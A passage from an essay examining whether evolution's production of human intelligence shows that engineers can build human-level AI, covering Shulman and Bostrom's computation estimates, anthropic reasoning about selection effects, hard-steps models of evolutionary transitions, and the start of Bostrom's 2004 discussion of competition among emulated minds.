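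The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Chalmers supported it with the usual point that people have foresight and evolution does not. He anticipated the objection that evolution might have needed an enormously complex history that nobody could duplicate, or extraordinary luck, so he added the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. If evolution produced intelligence by ordinary mechanical steps and without extraordinary luck, it is more plausible that people can produce it too.

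The new wording makes the second premise easier to defend but the first harder. Someone who suspects that evolution was extraordinarily lucky will now reject the first premise, denying that evolution produced intelligence nonmiraculously. The change shows where the disagreement is without settling it, and Chalmers said only that the argument makes a prima facie case.

### The argument from problem difficulty

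Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, and Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, wrote one of 26 published commentaries on Chalmers's paper. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, pointed out that people who appeal to evolution may be making either of two arguments. They called one the argument from problem difficulty:

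1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is not hard for evolution.
3. If it is not hard for evolution, then building a machine with human-level intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.
5. So engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before too long.

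Shulman and Bostrom regarded premise 1 as well established and were willing to grant premise 4. Premise 2 is less certain than it looks, because people would find that evolution had produced them, no matter how unlikely that was. Most of their paper is about this problem.

Under premise 3, if evolution solved a problem without much luck, engineers can solve it too. Evolution's success alone can't show this, since the premise is about engineers. Their record against evolution is mixed. Aeroplanes fly much faster than birds, but nobody has built a machine that grows from an egg, feeds itself and lays eggs, as a housefly does. Shulman and Bostrom therefore said that anyone who relies on premise 3 needs another reason for optimism about engineers, such as the growth of human problem-solving skill or the record of AI researchers in finding new methods.

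They added that the argument is pointless for anyone so optimistic that they expect engineers to solve even problems that were extremely difficult for evolution, because such a person already expects engineers to build AI.

Suppose a person thinks it equally likely that intelligence was easy or hard for evolution. She gives engineers an 80% chance of building human-level AI this century if it was easy, and 20% if it was hard. Her overall estimate is

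0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%,

and learning that it was easy would raise this to 80%. An optimist who says 95% in either case would learn nothing useful from evolution, and neither would a pessimist who says 5% in either case. The argument can move only people who think that evolution's difficulties are a fair guide to the difficulties engineers will have. Moravec had simply assumed that they are.

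### The argument from evolutionary algorithms

The other argument does without a general faith in engineers. It keeps premises 1 and 2 and continues:

3. Before long, people will have computers fast enough to run evolutionary algorithms that match, on a human timescale, all the selecting that natural selection did on the way to human intelligence.
4. So before long, people will be able to produce human-level intelligence by running evolutionary algorithms.

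This version is easier to test because its third premise is about quantities. One can estimate how much computing it would take to repeat evolution's work and how fast computers are improving, then calculate when computers would be powerful enough. It also requires less insight from engineers, who could evolve intelligence without understanding it.

Yudkowsky disliked the idea for that reason. In his 2008 essay *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, he listed it among the ways people convince themselves that they can build an AI without knowing how intelligence works. He granted that it would eventually succeed with enough computing power, but said it might require a computer the size of the Moon and simulations of a quintillion planets rather than one.

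### What Baum and Legg had said

Eric Baum, a physicist turned computer scientist, had already asked how evolution could have had enough trials for its search. Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, quotes the main passages from Baum's 2004 book *What Is Thought?* Baum treated human DNA as a program with about 80 million bits of real content. The simplest way to find a program is to try every possible one, starting with the shortest, but each extra bit doubles the number of candidates. He estimated very roughly that 10³⁵ creatures had lived during the search that led to humans. Since 2¹¹⁶ is about 10³⁵, that many trials could test every program of about 116 bits, which is less than fifteen letters of ordinary text. A thousand times as many creatures would add only ten bits, so even if the estimate were badly wrong, exhaustive search would fall far short of 80 million bits.

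Evolution must therefore have searched far more efficiently. Baum imagined an algorithm that could find the best program of *n* bits after only *n*⁴ trials. For 80 million bits that is

(8 × 10⁷)⁴ ≈ 4 × 10³¹,

which evolution could have managed. The fourth power was only a supposition, but he had some idea of where the efficiency came from. Selection keeps a design that works and tests one change at a time, so it finds out whether each change helps in combination with everything else. He also argued that evolution had become better at searching. One gene in effect means "build an eye here". Once such genes existed, evolution could try out new arrangements of whole body parts, where before it had been changing single letters of DNA, almost always uselessly. But it took billions of years to find them.

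Baum's account suggests that small improvements can lead to intelligence, but that even a good search may need something like 10³² trials. He tried evolving programs himself, and Times Higher Education's *Yes we think, but not like a machine does* describes two of the results. Programs that bid against each other for the right to make the next move did well at a task with blocks, for which he had given them a function that counted the blocks already in place. The results on Rubik's cube, where they had no such function, were unimpressive. Baum was not discouraged, because "Evolution had vastly more computational resources than we do."

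The physicist Steve Hsu drew a gloomier conclusion from the book. In a June 2008 blog post, *singularity ai and ieee*, he complained that most analyses of AI and computing power estimate what it takes to simulate a human brain, not what it takes to evolve one. The complaint also applies to Moravec's estimates. Hsu thought that even a very crude estimate of the computing needed to evolve a brain looked bad for AI, however far into the future one extended the trend in computing. He guessed that researchers' best hope was to cheat by copying the brain as closely as they could.

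That same month, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, agreed in his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008), that no computer in the foreseeable future could simulate evolution on the scale of a planet over billions of years. But he thought evolving an AI was a much smaller problem. Simple cells appeared about four billion years ago, and multicellular life took about three billion more years to appear. An engineer can skip those three billion years by giving the AI a ready-made virtual body. Selection could also start from a model of the human cortex, so evolution would only have to adjust a design that was already nearly right.

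Legg thought the largest saving would come from selecting for intelligence directly, whereas in nature its usefulness depends on an organism's way of life. An engineer could score candidates on very simple problems first, then gradually add harder ones while checking that they could still solve the easy ones. Legg hoped to turn the general measure of intelligence he had defined earlier in the thesis into such a score, though he admitted that nobody knew how well it would work. He warned that a misleading score can make even a simple problem practically unsolvable. Selecting too harshly is also a risk, because the whole population soon descends from a few similar individuals and stops improving.

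Legg concluded that computing power might still be the biggest obstacle after all these savings. He suggested asking the public to donate computer time, as people had already donated more than two million years of it to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

### Counting neurons

Neither Baum nor Legg had worked out the cost in operations, as Shulman and Bostrom now did. They began by leaving out what an engineer would not need to repeat. Computers run on electricity, for instance, so nobody has to reinvent the molecules that supply a cell with energy, although evolution may have spent much of its effort on them. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, and if the important ideas for AI are in nervous systems, the relevant part of evolution is no older. (Baum would have objected that some of the important ideas are older, since the way genes are organised is itself a great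 help in finding new designs.)

Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computation needed by counting neurons rather than animals, because scoring the candidates usually takes most of the computation in an evolutionary algorithm. To find out how intelligent a candidate is, the computer may have to simulate its brain while it grows, learns and thinks.

Most of them belong to insects. There are about 10¹⁹ insects alive at any time. A fruit fly has about 10⁵ neurons, an ant 250,000 and a honeybee almost a million, but most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Giving every insect as many as a fruit fly is therefore generous:

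10¹⁹ insects × 10⁵ neurons = 10²⁴ neurons.

They multiplied this by ten to allow for birds, reptiles, mammals and the tiny crustaceans called copepods, which gave a total of 10²⁵ neurons. Before agriculture there were fewer than 10⁷ people with fewer than 10¹¹ neurons each, so humans contributed less than one ten-millionth of the total.

The next step is to estimate the computing power needed to simulate a neuron, measured in FLOPS (arithmetic operations per second). A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOPS, and the standard electrical model, named after Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, takes 1.2 million. Dividing each neuron into many compartments requires another thousand to ten thousand times as much. Models that treat groups of neurons as units need a hundred to a thousand times less than the simple one.

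The simulation also has to be fast. To get through a billion years of evolution in one year, it must run a billion times faster than life, so the computer needs

10²⁵ neurons × FLOPS per neuron × 10⁹.

| Model | FLOPS per neuron | Computer needed, in FLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons as units | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley neurons | 1.2 million | about 10⁴⁰ |
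| Neurons in many compartments | about 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | about 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

Shulman and Bostrom gave a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. The upper end follows from their inputs, but the lower end should be 10³⁴, a thousand times higher than what they printed, and nothing else in their calculation explains the difference.

The fastest computer at the time, Japan's K computer, managed 10¹⁶ FLOPS. Ordinary computers had recently taken about 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful, which is close to the doubling every two years that people call Moore's law. At that rate, the time needed to reach each figure is:

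- 10³¹ FLOPS: 15 factors of ten × 6.7 years ≈ 100 years
- 10³⁴ FLOPS: 18 × 6.7 ≈ 121 years
- 10⁴⁴ FLOPS: 28 × 6.7 ≈ 188 years

Shulman and Bostrom wrote that even a century of Moore's law would not be enough. A century falls about six months short with their printed lower figure and two decades short with the corrected one, so the error made their conclusion look weaker than it was.

Spending more would help only a little. A thousand such computers running for ten years would provide 10,000 times as much computation, equivalent to about 27 years of progress. If each computer in the search for extraterrestrials ran at a billion operations a second, the two million years of donated time would fall short of even the least demanding simulation by a factor of about 5 × 10¹⁸.

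The trend may not last. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, notes that the semiconductor industry kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 only by spending far more on research, while the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold. Many forecasters expected the trend to end in the 2020s, and most of the others thought it had already ended.

Insects account for a surprisingly large share of the computation. They are not human ancestors, so almost all of this computation would go to lineages that contributed nothing to the human brain. Leaving them out would make the estimate far smaller, but it would also assume that the engineers knew from the start which lineage would succeed. Someone rerunning evolution would not know that and would have to simulate the unsuccessful lineages too.

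### How much an engineer could save

Shulman and Bostrom thought an engineer trying to produce intelligence could do it with much less computing than evolution, which was not directed toward that goal. A larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, so in many environments its disadvantages outweigh its benefits. If most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from learning. Under these conditions, genes that improve intelligence spread slowly, which also delays any later improvement that depends on them.

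Much of natural selection also acts on things other than intelligence. For example, hosts keep evolving new defences and parasites keep evolving ways around them, which may not make the hosts any more intelligent. Lethal mutations recur in every generation, and selection has to eliminate them each time because it has no record of which mutations are lethal. It also makes no use of the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects. A programmer could easily record failures and avoid repeating them.

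Selection can also get stuck at a *local optimum*, a design that every small change makes worse. A lineage that reaches one may stay there even if a much better design exists. An engineer who notices this can allow larger changes for a while, or set a series of tasks that gradually get harder, as Legg had proposed.

The computation needed for the environment is harder to estimate. The figures above cover only brains, not the bodies and surroundings that animals need to show what they can do. Simulating the world in full physical detail would take far too much computation. Researchers could use real robots instead, but these can't run faster than real time, so the important steps might take millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that any of this would be necessary. They thought an artificial environment that rewarded abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature,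 and that a good test could judge a candidate without simulating its whole life. That is plausible, but in 2012 nobody had evolved anything close to general intelligence in any environment. Their figure is an upper bound only if they were right about this, and if intelligence did not evolve on Earth by luck so rare that repeating it would take many planets.

They could not say how large these savings would be. "For aught we know," they wrote, the total could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The next table applies each figure to the corrected range and shows how many more years of Moore's law would be needed, starting from 10¹⁶ FLOPS.

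| Saving | Computer needed, in FLOPS | Years of Moore's law |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ | 121 to 188 |
| 5 factors of ten | 10²⁹ to 10³⁹ | 87 to 154 |
| 10 factors of ten | 10²⁴ to 10³⁴ | 54 to 121 |
| 25 factors of ten | 10⁹ to 10¹⁹ | 0 to 20 |

If the largest guess at the possible reduction in computation is right and simple models of neurons are good enough, an ordinary laptop of 2012 had more than enough power to evolve a human-level mind. If the smallest guess is right and neurons need detailed models, the wait is a century and a half. The calculation therefore gives hardly any information about when AI will arrive. It does show that simply repeating evolution can't succeed, and that the plan's supporters have to explain how to reduce the computation by perhaps twenty orders of magnitude.

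### Back to problem difficulty

Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the savings would be large enough and concluded that the argument from evolutionary algorithms probably fails. This is an objection only to evolving an AI the way nature evolved people. Engineers built aeroplanes even though evolving one from a population of gliders by random changes would have been just as impractical.

But if that argument fails, supporters of the feasibility argument have to return to the argument from problem difficulty, as Shulman and Bostrom acknowledged. They thought its premises might be easier to support intuitively. Returning to it is a step backwards, because the other version was attractive for replacing an intuition about engineers with an estimate.

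Chalmers moved in the same direction. Arkady Plotnitsky, a cultural theorist, had objected in another of the commentaries that evolution might be too complex for anyone to reproduce in the time allowed. In his 2012 reply, also called *The Singularity*, Chalmers answered that people need only run a process similar enough to produce an intelligent system, perhaps by a quite different route, rather than reproduce the whole history. He admitted that he had no knockdown argument that this was possible within centuries, but said he would be surprised if it were not. Because of this worry and the one about luck, he decided it was probably best to give evolution "a secondary role" and to rely mainly on brain emulation, the simulation of a human brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. Emulation needs no search, because it copies the design that evolution found. He allowed about three centuries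 for it, which he described as a conservative guess.

The estimate outlasted the argument it was meant to test. Bostrom reused the calculation in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which had far more readers than the paper, and a version of it became the upper limit in an influential 2020 forecast. In a September 2014 thread from a LessWrong reading group on the book, *superintelligence reading group 3 ai and uploads*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano rounded the range to between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ FLOPS for a year and asked how much of that money could buy. He valued success at about $500 billion, enough for roughly 10,000 very large supercomputers, or 10²⁰ FLOPS. That leaves a gap of 10 to 20 orders of magnitude, which he expected to shrink by only five orders of magnitude in the next 35 years, and by less if hardware progress slowed. His lower figure depends on the one that Shulman and Bostrom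 printed. If the least demanding simulation needs 10³⁴ FLOPS, $500 billion would have left a gap of at least 14 orders of magnitude.

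## Whether our own existence can show that intelligence evolves easily

Shulman and Bostrom set out two versions of the feasibility argument, both based on the premise that intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce. Human existence is weak evidence for this premise, because a planet where intelligence never evolved would have no observers.

### Planets that can't answer the survey

An *observation selection effect* is a bias that arises because only certain situations contain anyone to observe them. It is an extreme form of sampling bias. Bostrom (2005) gives the example of the magazine *Literary Digest*, which surveyed a huge number of Americans in 1936 and predicted a big win for the Republican presidential candidate, who lost in a landslide. Too many of the people who responded were likely Republican voters. Earth's history is a worse sample for judging how easily intelligence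 evolves, because a planet without intelligent life has no one on it to make the judgment.

Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In the first, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce an intelligent species. In the second, workable designs are so rare that only one living planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ produces one. The observable universe has roughly 10²⁴ stars, so the whole universe would have to be vastly larger for this to happen even once. In either case, every civilisation finds that evolution produced it. An engineer who infers from our existence that intelligence evolves easily would therefore draw the same conclusion in the second case, where it would be badly wrong.

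The problem doesn't affect everything that evolved. Shulman's talk slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, contrast intelligence with sonar. People could have existed without bats, so if sonar were extremely hard to evolve, they would probably live on a planet that lacked it. Suppose that under one theory 1% of planets with civilisations also have sonar, and under another all of them do. Finding sonar on Earth multiplies the odds of the second theory relative to the first by a hundred. This reasoning doesn't work for intelligence itself, or for anything human intelligence required, such as nervous systems, complex cells or the origin of life.

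### Ten rooms or a thousand

Philosophers have two leading proposals for how to reason about selection effects, and they conflict. Shulman and Bostrom explain them with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people, each alone in a numbered room. If it lands tails, God creates a thousand. One of the people created, who knows all this, sees that their room number is ten or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

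Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption* (SSA), people should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class, meaning the group they count themselves as part of. Before she reads the number, she should think heads and tails equally likely. After heads, everyone is in one of the first ten rooms. After tails, only ten people in a thousand are. So the probability of heads is

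(½ × 1) ÷ (½ × 1 + ½ × 1/100) = 100/101,

or about 99%.

The *Self-Indication Assumption* (SIA) adds a step before this. It treats a person's own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which many observers exist. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, so she should start out thinking tails a hundred times as likely as heads. The low room number then favours heads by a hundred to one, and the two factors cancel:

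heads : tails = (10 × 1) : (1,000 × 1/100) = 10 : 10.

She ends up with even odds.

Shulman describes a case in which almost everyone reasons in line with SIA, even though SIA may sound like a trick. A radio show flips a coin and phones one random number from the directory if it lands heads, or a hundred if it lands tails. Someone who gets a call should think tails much more likely. People dispute whether being born is like getting a call, since everyone in the directory exists whether or not they are called, but nobody exists before being created.

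SSA has a weakness too, because its result depends on the choice of reference class. If the woman's reference class includes only people in the first ten rooms, her room number gives her no evidence and she should stay at even odds.

### Why the second assumption looks too cheap

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with a reference class such as evolved intelligent beings, the mere fact that humans exist is not evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. All such beings come from planets where intelligence evolved, whether that happens on most planets or on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Someone who started with even odds that intelligence evolves easily would need other evidence to change them.

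Under SIA, the same person should be absurdly confident that intelligence evolves easily. The easy universe contains about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with people like us, so the odds in its favour rise by that factor. If biologists then found evidence that favoured the hard universe by 10²⁴ to one, the odds would still be 10⁹⁷⁶ to one in favour of the easy universe.

Shulman and Bostrom qualify this argument. Under SIA, the only observers who count are those who see what we see, which is a planet where intelligence took 4.5 billion years to appear and no sign of other civilisations. If intelligence arose quickly and everywhere, fewer civilisations might be in that position, because most would have arisen earlier or because another civilisation would have colonised the Earth before humans evolved. Advanced civilisations might also run huge numbers of computer simulations of people like us,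 in which case a few civilisations could account for nearly all such observers. SIA is therefore compatible with intelligence being some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, though it still almost rules out a rate as low as one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

Many people think this conclusion comes too easily, since it settles a question about biology with hardly any biology. The same reasoning also proves too much, because anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many people like us would have to become certain of it. A reader in a LessWrong thread about the paper, *[LINK] How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, answered that this only shows that people should not mess about with infinity. But the problem also arises with finite numbers. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is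 Rare*, imagine a theory on which every planet has an enormous but finite number of copies on "other planes". A believer in SIA would find even this silly theory hard to reject, because the number of extra observers can outweigh any initial implausibility.

I don't think the feasibility argument should depend on the self-indication assumption (SIA). Accepting SIA makes evolution's history almost unnecessary to the argument, and readers who don't accept it will want to know what that history can show under the self-sampling assumption (SSA).

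### What other clever animals can show

The selection effect guarantees that a civilisation will find at least one case of every ability its ancestors needed, but not a second case in an unrelated lineage. Convergent evolution, which Moravec had illustrated with octopuses and birds, is therefore better evidence that intelligence evolves easily than the existence of people is.

Shulman and Bostrom date the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny wormlike creature, to at least 560 million years ago. They also add to Moravec's examples. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose last common ancestor with humans lived about 100 million years ago, use tools and pass the mirror test, which checks whether an animal recognises its own reflection.

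These animals are evidence against one way intelligence might have been hard to evolve. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that every stage was easy, and a 20% chance to each of three places for a nearly impossible step: before the first nervous systems, between those and a crow's brain, or between a crow's brain and a human's. The animals rule out the second possibility. Rescaling the remaining 80% to 100% raises the chance that intelligence was easy from 40% to 50%, but it also raises the chance of a nearly impossible step between crows and humans from 20% to 25%. Convergent evolution therefore supports the premise modestly, and a larger share of the remaining doubt concerns the stage between crows and humans.

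All these lineages inherited their neurons from a common ancestor, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that they may have inherited something less visible too. Eyes, for example, evolved many times, but they all use opsin proteins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the ancestor already had. Some obscure feature of the ancestral worm could likewise have made large brains possible later, and Earth could have been extraordinarily lucky that this feature evolved.

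Even if no such luck was involved, the way an octopus solves problems may not scale up to human-level intelligence. Similarly, chess programs beat every human at chess, but nobody can turn their methods into general intelligence. No other species has reached human-level intelligence, which looks like evidence that the final steps towards it are hard.

That last fact is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first species to evolve humanlike intelligence may stop others from evolving it. Humans have caused mass extinctions and taken over the role of dominant tool-user. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, suggest that humanlike intelligence may have evolved several times among our close relatives before humans "pulled up the ladder". Researchers still debate whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals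 to extinction. Even if they did, Neanderthals were so closely related to modern humans that their intelligence would add little to the evidence from our own.

### Carter's coincidence

The other evidence that survives is about timing, and the first part of it counts against the premise. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence had taken nearly five billion years to appear on Earth, while the Sun would burn for about ten billion. The first time depends on mutation and selection, and the second on how fast a star uses up its hydrogen. Nothing obvious connects them, so they could easily have differed by a factor of a million, but they differ by a factor of only about two.

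Carter considered how long evolution would typically need to produce intelligent observers. If it typically needed far less time than a star provides, people should probably have found themselves on a much younger Earth. If it needed about the same time, the match would be a coincidence. If it needed far more, nearly every planet would run out of time, and on the few where observers evolved in time, they would most likely appear well into the available period. Carter thought this last possibility was the best explanation, which would make intelligent life very rare.

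He modelled this with *hard steps*, evolutionary transitions whose expected waiting time is longer than the planet stays habitable. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) compares a hard step to throwing two sixes in a row with a die. This takes 42 throws on average, so it is easy with hundreds of throws but hard with a dozen.

Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, studied how the timing of such steps would look to a survivor. His example, as Shulman and Bostrom quote it, is a person who has to open five locks one after another by trial and error. On average the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. With no time limit, you could easily tell the locks apart by how long each one took. Now suppose everyone has only an hour for all five, and you hear only about people who succeed. In Hanson's sample success, the locks took 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours.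 The first two times probably belong to the easy locks, but the other three look alike.

This happens because a hard lock is almost equally likely to open at any moment within a single hour. For the 100-hour lock, the chance per minute of its first opening falls by only about 1% over the hour, and for a lock that takes a million years, the fall is negligible. Among attempts that succeed within the hour, the two locks therefore have practically the same distribution of opening times. So if people could not have existed without a step, a short wait for it in the fossil record doesn't show that it was easy.

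### Counting the hard steps

Timing can still limit how many hard steps there were. Take a step that has a small constant chance λ of happening in any year. The chance that it has happened by time *t* is about λ*t*. With two steps in order, the first can happen at any moment *s* before *t*, which leaves *t* − *s* for the second. Adding up over every possible *s* gives λ₁λ₂*t*²/2. Each further step raises the power of *t* by one, so for *n* steps the chance of finishing by *t* is

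λ₁λ₂…λₙ*t*ⁿ/*n*!.

The chance of finishing by the deadline *T* is the same expression with *T* in place of *t*. To find the chance that a planet finished by *t*, given that it finished by *T*, divide the first by the second. The λs and the *n*! cancel, leaving

(*t*/*T*)ⁿ.

Shulman and Bostrom report Hanson's result that with seven hard steps and 1.1 billion years of habitability left, only 21% of planets that evolve intelligence would do so as early as Earth did. If Earth has been habitable for 4.4 billion years, then *T* is 5.5 billion, *t*/*T* is 0.8, and 0.8⁷ is indeed 0.21. Other numbers of steps give:

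| Hard steps | Chance of finishing as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 12 | 7% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 2 in 10 billion |

Shulman put the likely number of steps at between zero and seven. The upper limit is rough, since an outcome with a 21% chance is not surprising. A dozen steps would still not be absurd, though a hundred would be.

The same formula gives an average finishing time of *nT*/(*n* + 1), so a planet with *n* hard steps should on average have *T*/(*n* + 1) left when it completes them. Earth has 1.1 billion years left out of 5.5 billion, which best matches *n* = 4. Carter first estimated one or two steps, because he thought the Earth had about five billion years left. After climate models lowered the estimate of the remaining time to about one billion years, he raised his number to between four and eight. He preferred five if life began on Earth and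 six if it began on Mars.

The model also implies that a short period is unlikely to contain several hard steps. If there were seven hard steps and the last was the arrival of humans, the other six should be scattered at random over the previous 4.4 billion years. The chance that any of them fell within the six million years since humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor is about 6 × 6 million ÷ 4.4 billion, or 0.8%. Shulman and Bostrom therefore infer with high confidence that this period contains at most one hard step.

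The calculation doesn't show that getting from an ape's brain to a human's was easy. The timing of evolution can rule out a long series of hard steps, but it leaves room for one, and one is enough to make intelligence arbitrarily rare. The waiting times cancelled out of the formula, so the fossil dates would look the same whether that step typically takes ten billion years or 10¹⁰⁰⁰ years.

The model can also fail to detect an improbable step if each planet gets only one chance at it. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly everywhere, the first kind to appear shuts out all later kinds, and only one kind in a million can evolve into a human-level brain. Most planets would then never evolve human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that the few that did would have the same timetable as planets where intelligence evolved easily.

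### The verdict of 2012

Shulman and Bostrom concluded that SIA strongly supports the premise that intelligence was not hard to evolve, while SSA offers "a mixed picture and perhaps moderate support". Overall, they wrote, "observation selection effects do not cripple the evolutionary argument". But they did not claim to have established the premise. They said that, without SIA, the available evidence is consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve, although it rules out many of the ways that could be true.

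They are optimistic partly because an AI engineer doesn't have to repeat every hard step. If the very unlikely steps were the origin of life and the complex cell, intelligent life may be extremely rare, but the argument that AI is feasible loses very little, because computers don't need cells. The argument depends on the steps after the first nervous systems being fairly easy. Convergent evolution is evidence of this for most of that period, up to animals like crows, and timing limits the number of hard steps in the most recent part. I think their verdict is about right, but neither kind of evidence rules out a single very hard step from clever animal to human, the step AI researchers most need to be easy.

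### Waiting times, estimated from the fossils

Carter assumed that some steps were hard and tried to count them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead chose up to four transitions (the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction, and human language and intelligence) and estimated how long each would typically take. To reflect near-total ignorance, they first gave equal probability, for each transition, to every factor of ten between the time a bacterium takes to divide and ten billion billion years. They then updated on the dates in the fossil record, correcting for the fact that observers exist only on planets where all the transitions happened in time.

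The dates ruled out very short waiting times but not very long ones. When all four transitions were included, the starting assumptions gave an 18% probability that a planet like Earth has more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence before it becomes uninhabitable. The update lowered that probability to about 0.03%.

This is a serious challenge to the premise as Shulman and Bostrom worded it. However, the estimate of how rare intelligence is depends heavily on the longest waiting time that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allowed. The fossils fit a wait of a trillion years as well as one of a billion billion, so the choice between them depends entirely on the starting assumptions. With three transitions, the upper limit would have to be about 40 billion years to leave even a 10% probability that a planet like Earth has a better than one-in-ten chance of evolving intelligence. Snyder-Beattie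 and colleagues consider such a low limit unreasonable because nobody knows how these transitions happened.

We can infer less about AI from this result. In the four-step version, the last transition runs from sexual reproduction, 1.2 billion years ago, to human language, so it includes the first animals and the first neurons. Any of these steps could account for a very long expected wait. The paper suggests that language might have needed a rare combination of genes that were useless separately. If so, evolution was lucky at the step where luck most weakens the feasibility argument. Language models have since acquired language, but they learned it from human writing, so engineers benefited from whatever luck evolution had.

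Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, modelled hard steps that disasters can undo. In their model, hard steps can come in quick clusters, and they speed up towards the present if disasters hit complex life harder than simple life. Earlier counts of hard steps based on timing may therefore be too low, as may the 0.8% chance of a second hard step since our split from chimpanzees.

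### Were there any hard steps at all?

Mills and colleagues, who include specialists in the history of the Earth and astronomers, question the reasoning that led Carter to propose hard steps. Carter had written that it was hard to think of a reason why humans should have arrived so late if intelligence evolves quickly. They answer that earth scientists can easily think of one, which is that the early atmosphere had too little oxygen. The highest permanent settlements suggest that people need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level, and the atmosphere has reliably had that much only for about the last 400 million years. Humans therefore could not have lived here for the first 91% of Earth's history, however easily they evolve.

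They also doubt that the supposed hard steps were unique. A transition may look unique because its other instances died out. Nearly all plants and algae, for instance, owe their photosynthesis to a single ancient merger between a complex cell and a bacterium. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had independently gained photosynthesis in much the same way about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody today would know. In other cases, the first lineage to make a transition may have taken all the available space, or changed the planet so much that no other lineage could make the same transition.

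If this is right, the premise is much more plausible, because intelligence may be likely on any planet whose surface changes as Earth's did. Mills and colleagues say they have only offered a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not falsified it. Their alternative also requires the rise of oxygen to be likely, since otherwise intelligence would still depend on luck, though in geology rather than biology. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version of their model in which the last two transitions had to wait for oxygen. This made faster evolution more plausible, but the model still gave more than 60% probability to cases where a planet has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of evolving intelligence.

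The oxygen window makes timing more informative about the evolution of brains. If humans became possible 400 million years ago and the window stays open for about another billion years, they arrived early in it. The chance of arriving this early is 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or 29%, with one hard step inside the window, 8% with two, and 2% with three. The late rise of oxygen is therefore evidence against a series of hard steps between early land animals and humans, but it is again consistent with a single hard step.

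Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, defends the hard steps model while accepting that the planet imposed long delays. After each early step, he adds a period during which the next one can't happen. If these periods total 1.5 billion years, the best estimate falls from four hard steps to two or three. His candidates are oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, the complex cell, and the arrival of humans. He includes humans because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the past 500 million years.

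Telescopes may be able to test part of this disagreement. Watson predicts that astronomers will almost certainly not find planets with oxygen-rich atmospheres made by life, while Mills and colleagues expect such atmospheres to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Finding one would count against photosynthesis as a hard step, since only a second, independent case can rule out an extremely long wait for a step to evolve. It would provide almost no evidence about the step from clever animals to people, for which the useful discovery would be signs of technology on another planet.

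## Bostrom's uses of evolution to reason about machine goals, 2004 to 2014

In his work with Shulman, Bostrom asked whether evolution shows that people can build AI. In other work, he used evolution to reason about what future minds would want. Evolution can affect what future minds want in two ways. It can produce a mind, as natural selection produced the human brain, in which case the mind's goals depend on how that process worked. It can also act on existing minds, through competition that makes some common and others rare.

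Bostrom wrote first about competition, in 2004, and later about design, which is the subject of Yudkowsky's goals argument. Competition can produce a bad result even if every design succeeds. A company might give its AIs exactly the goals it intended and still lose the market to a rival whose AIs have fewer moral constraints.

### Outsourcers and hobbyists

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argued that evolution could go on producing more complex and intelligent things while eliminating everything people care about. He was responding to the comforting idea, with which the paper began, that life has progressed from bacteria to people and will probably keep improving. He answered that the past record may owe a lot to luck.

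Bostrom's first scenario assumes that people can run as software, in the form of emulated brains. Copying a program takes minutes, so a population of such people could grow as fast as anyone could build computers for it, and selection could change it very quickly. An emulated person might find it cheaper to hire a program for arithmetic than to do sums herself, then hire one to put her thoughts into words and another to make decisions about her personal life. Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, describes this as learning to hand over all our thinking to outside programs that aren't conscious. Anyone who refused would have higher costs and lose business to those who didn't. The economy may eventually be highly advanced but contain no one whose welfare matters.

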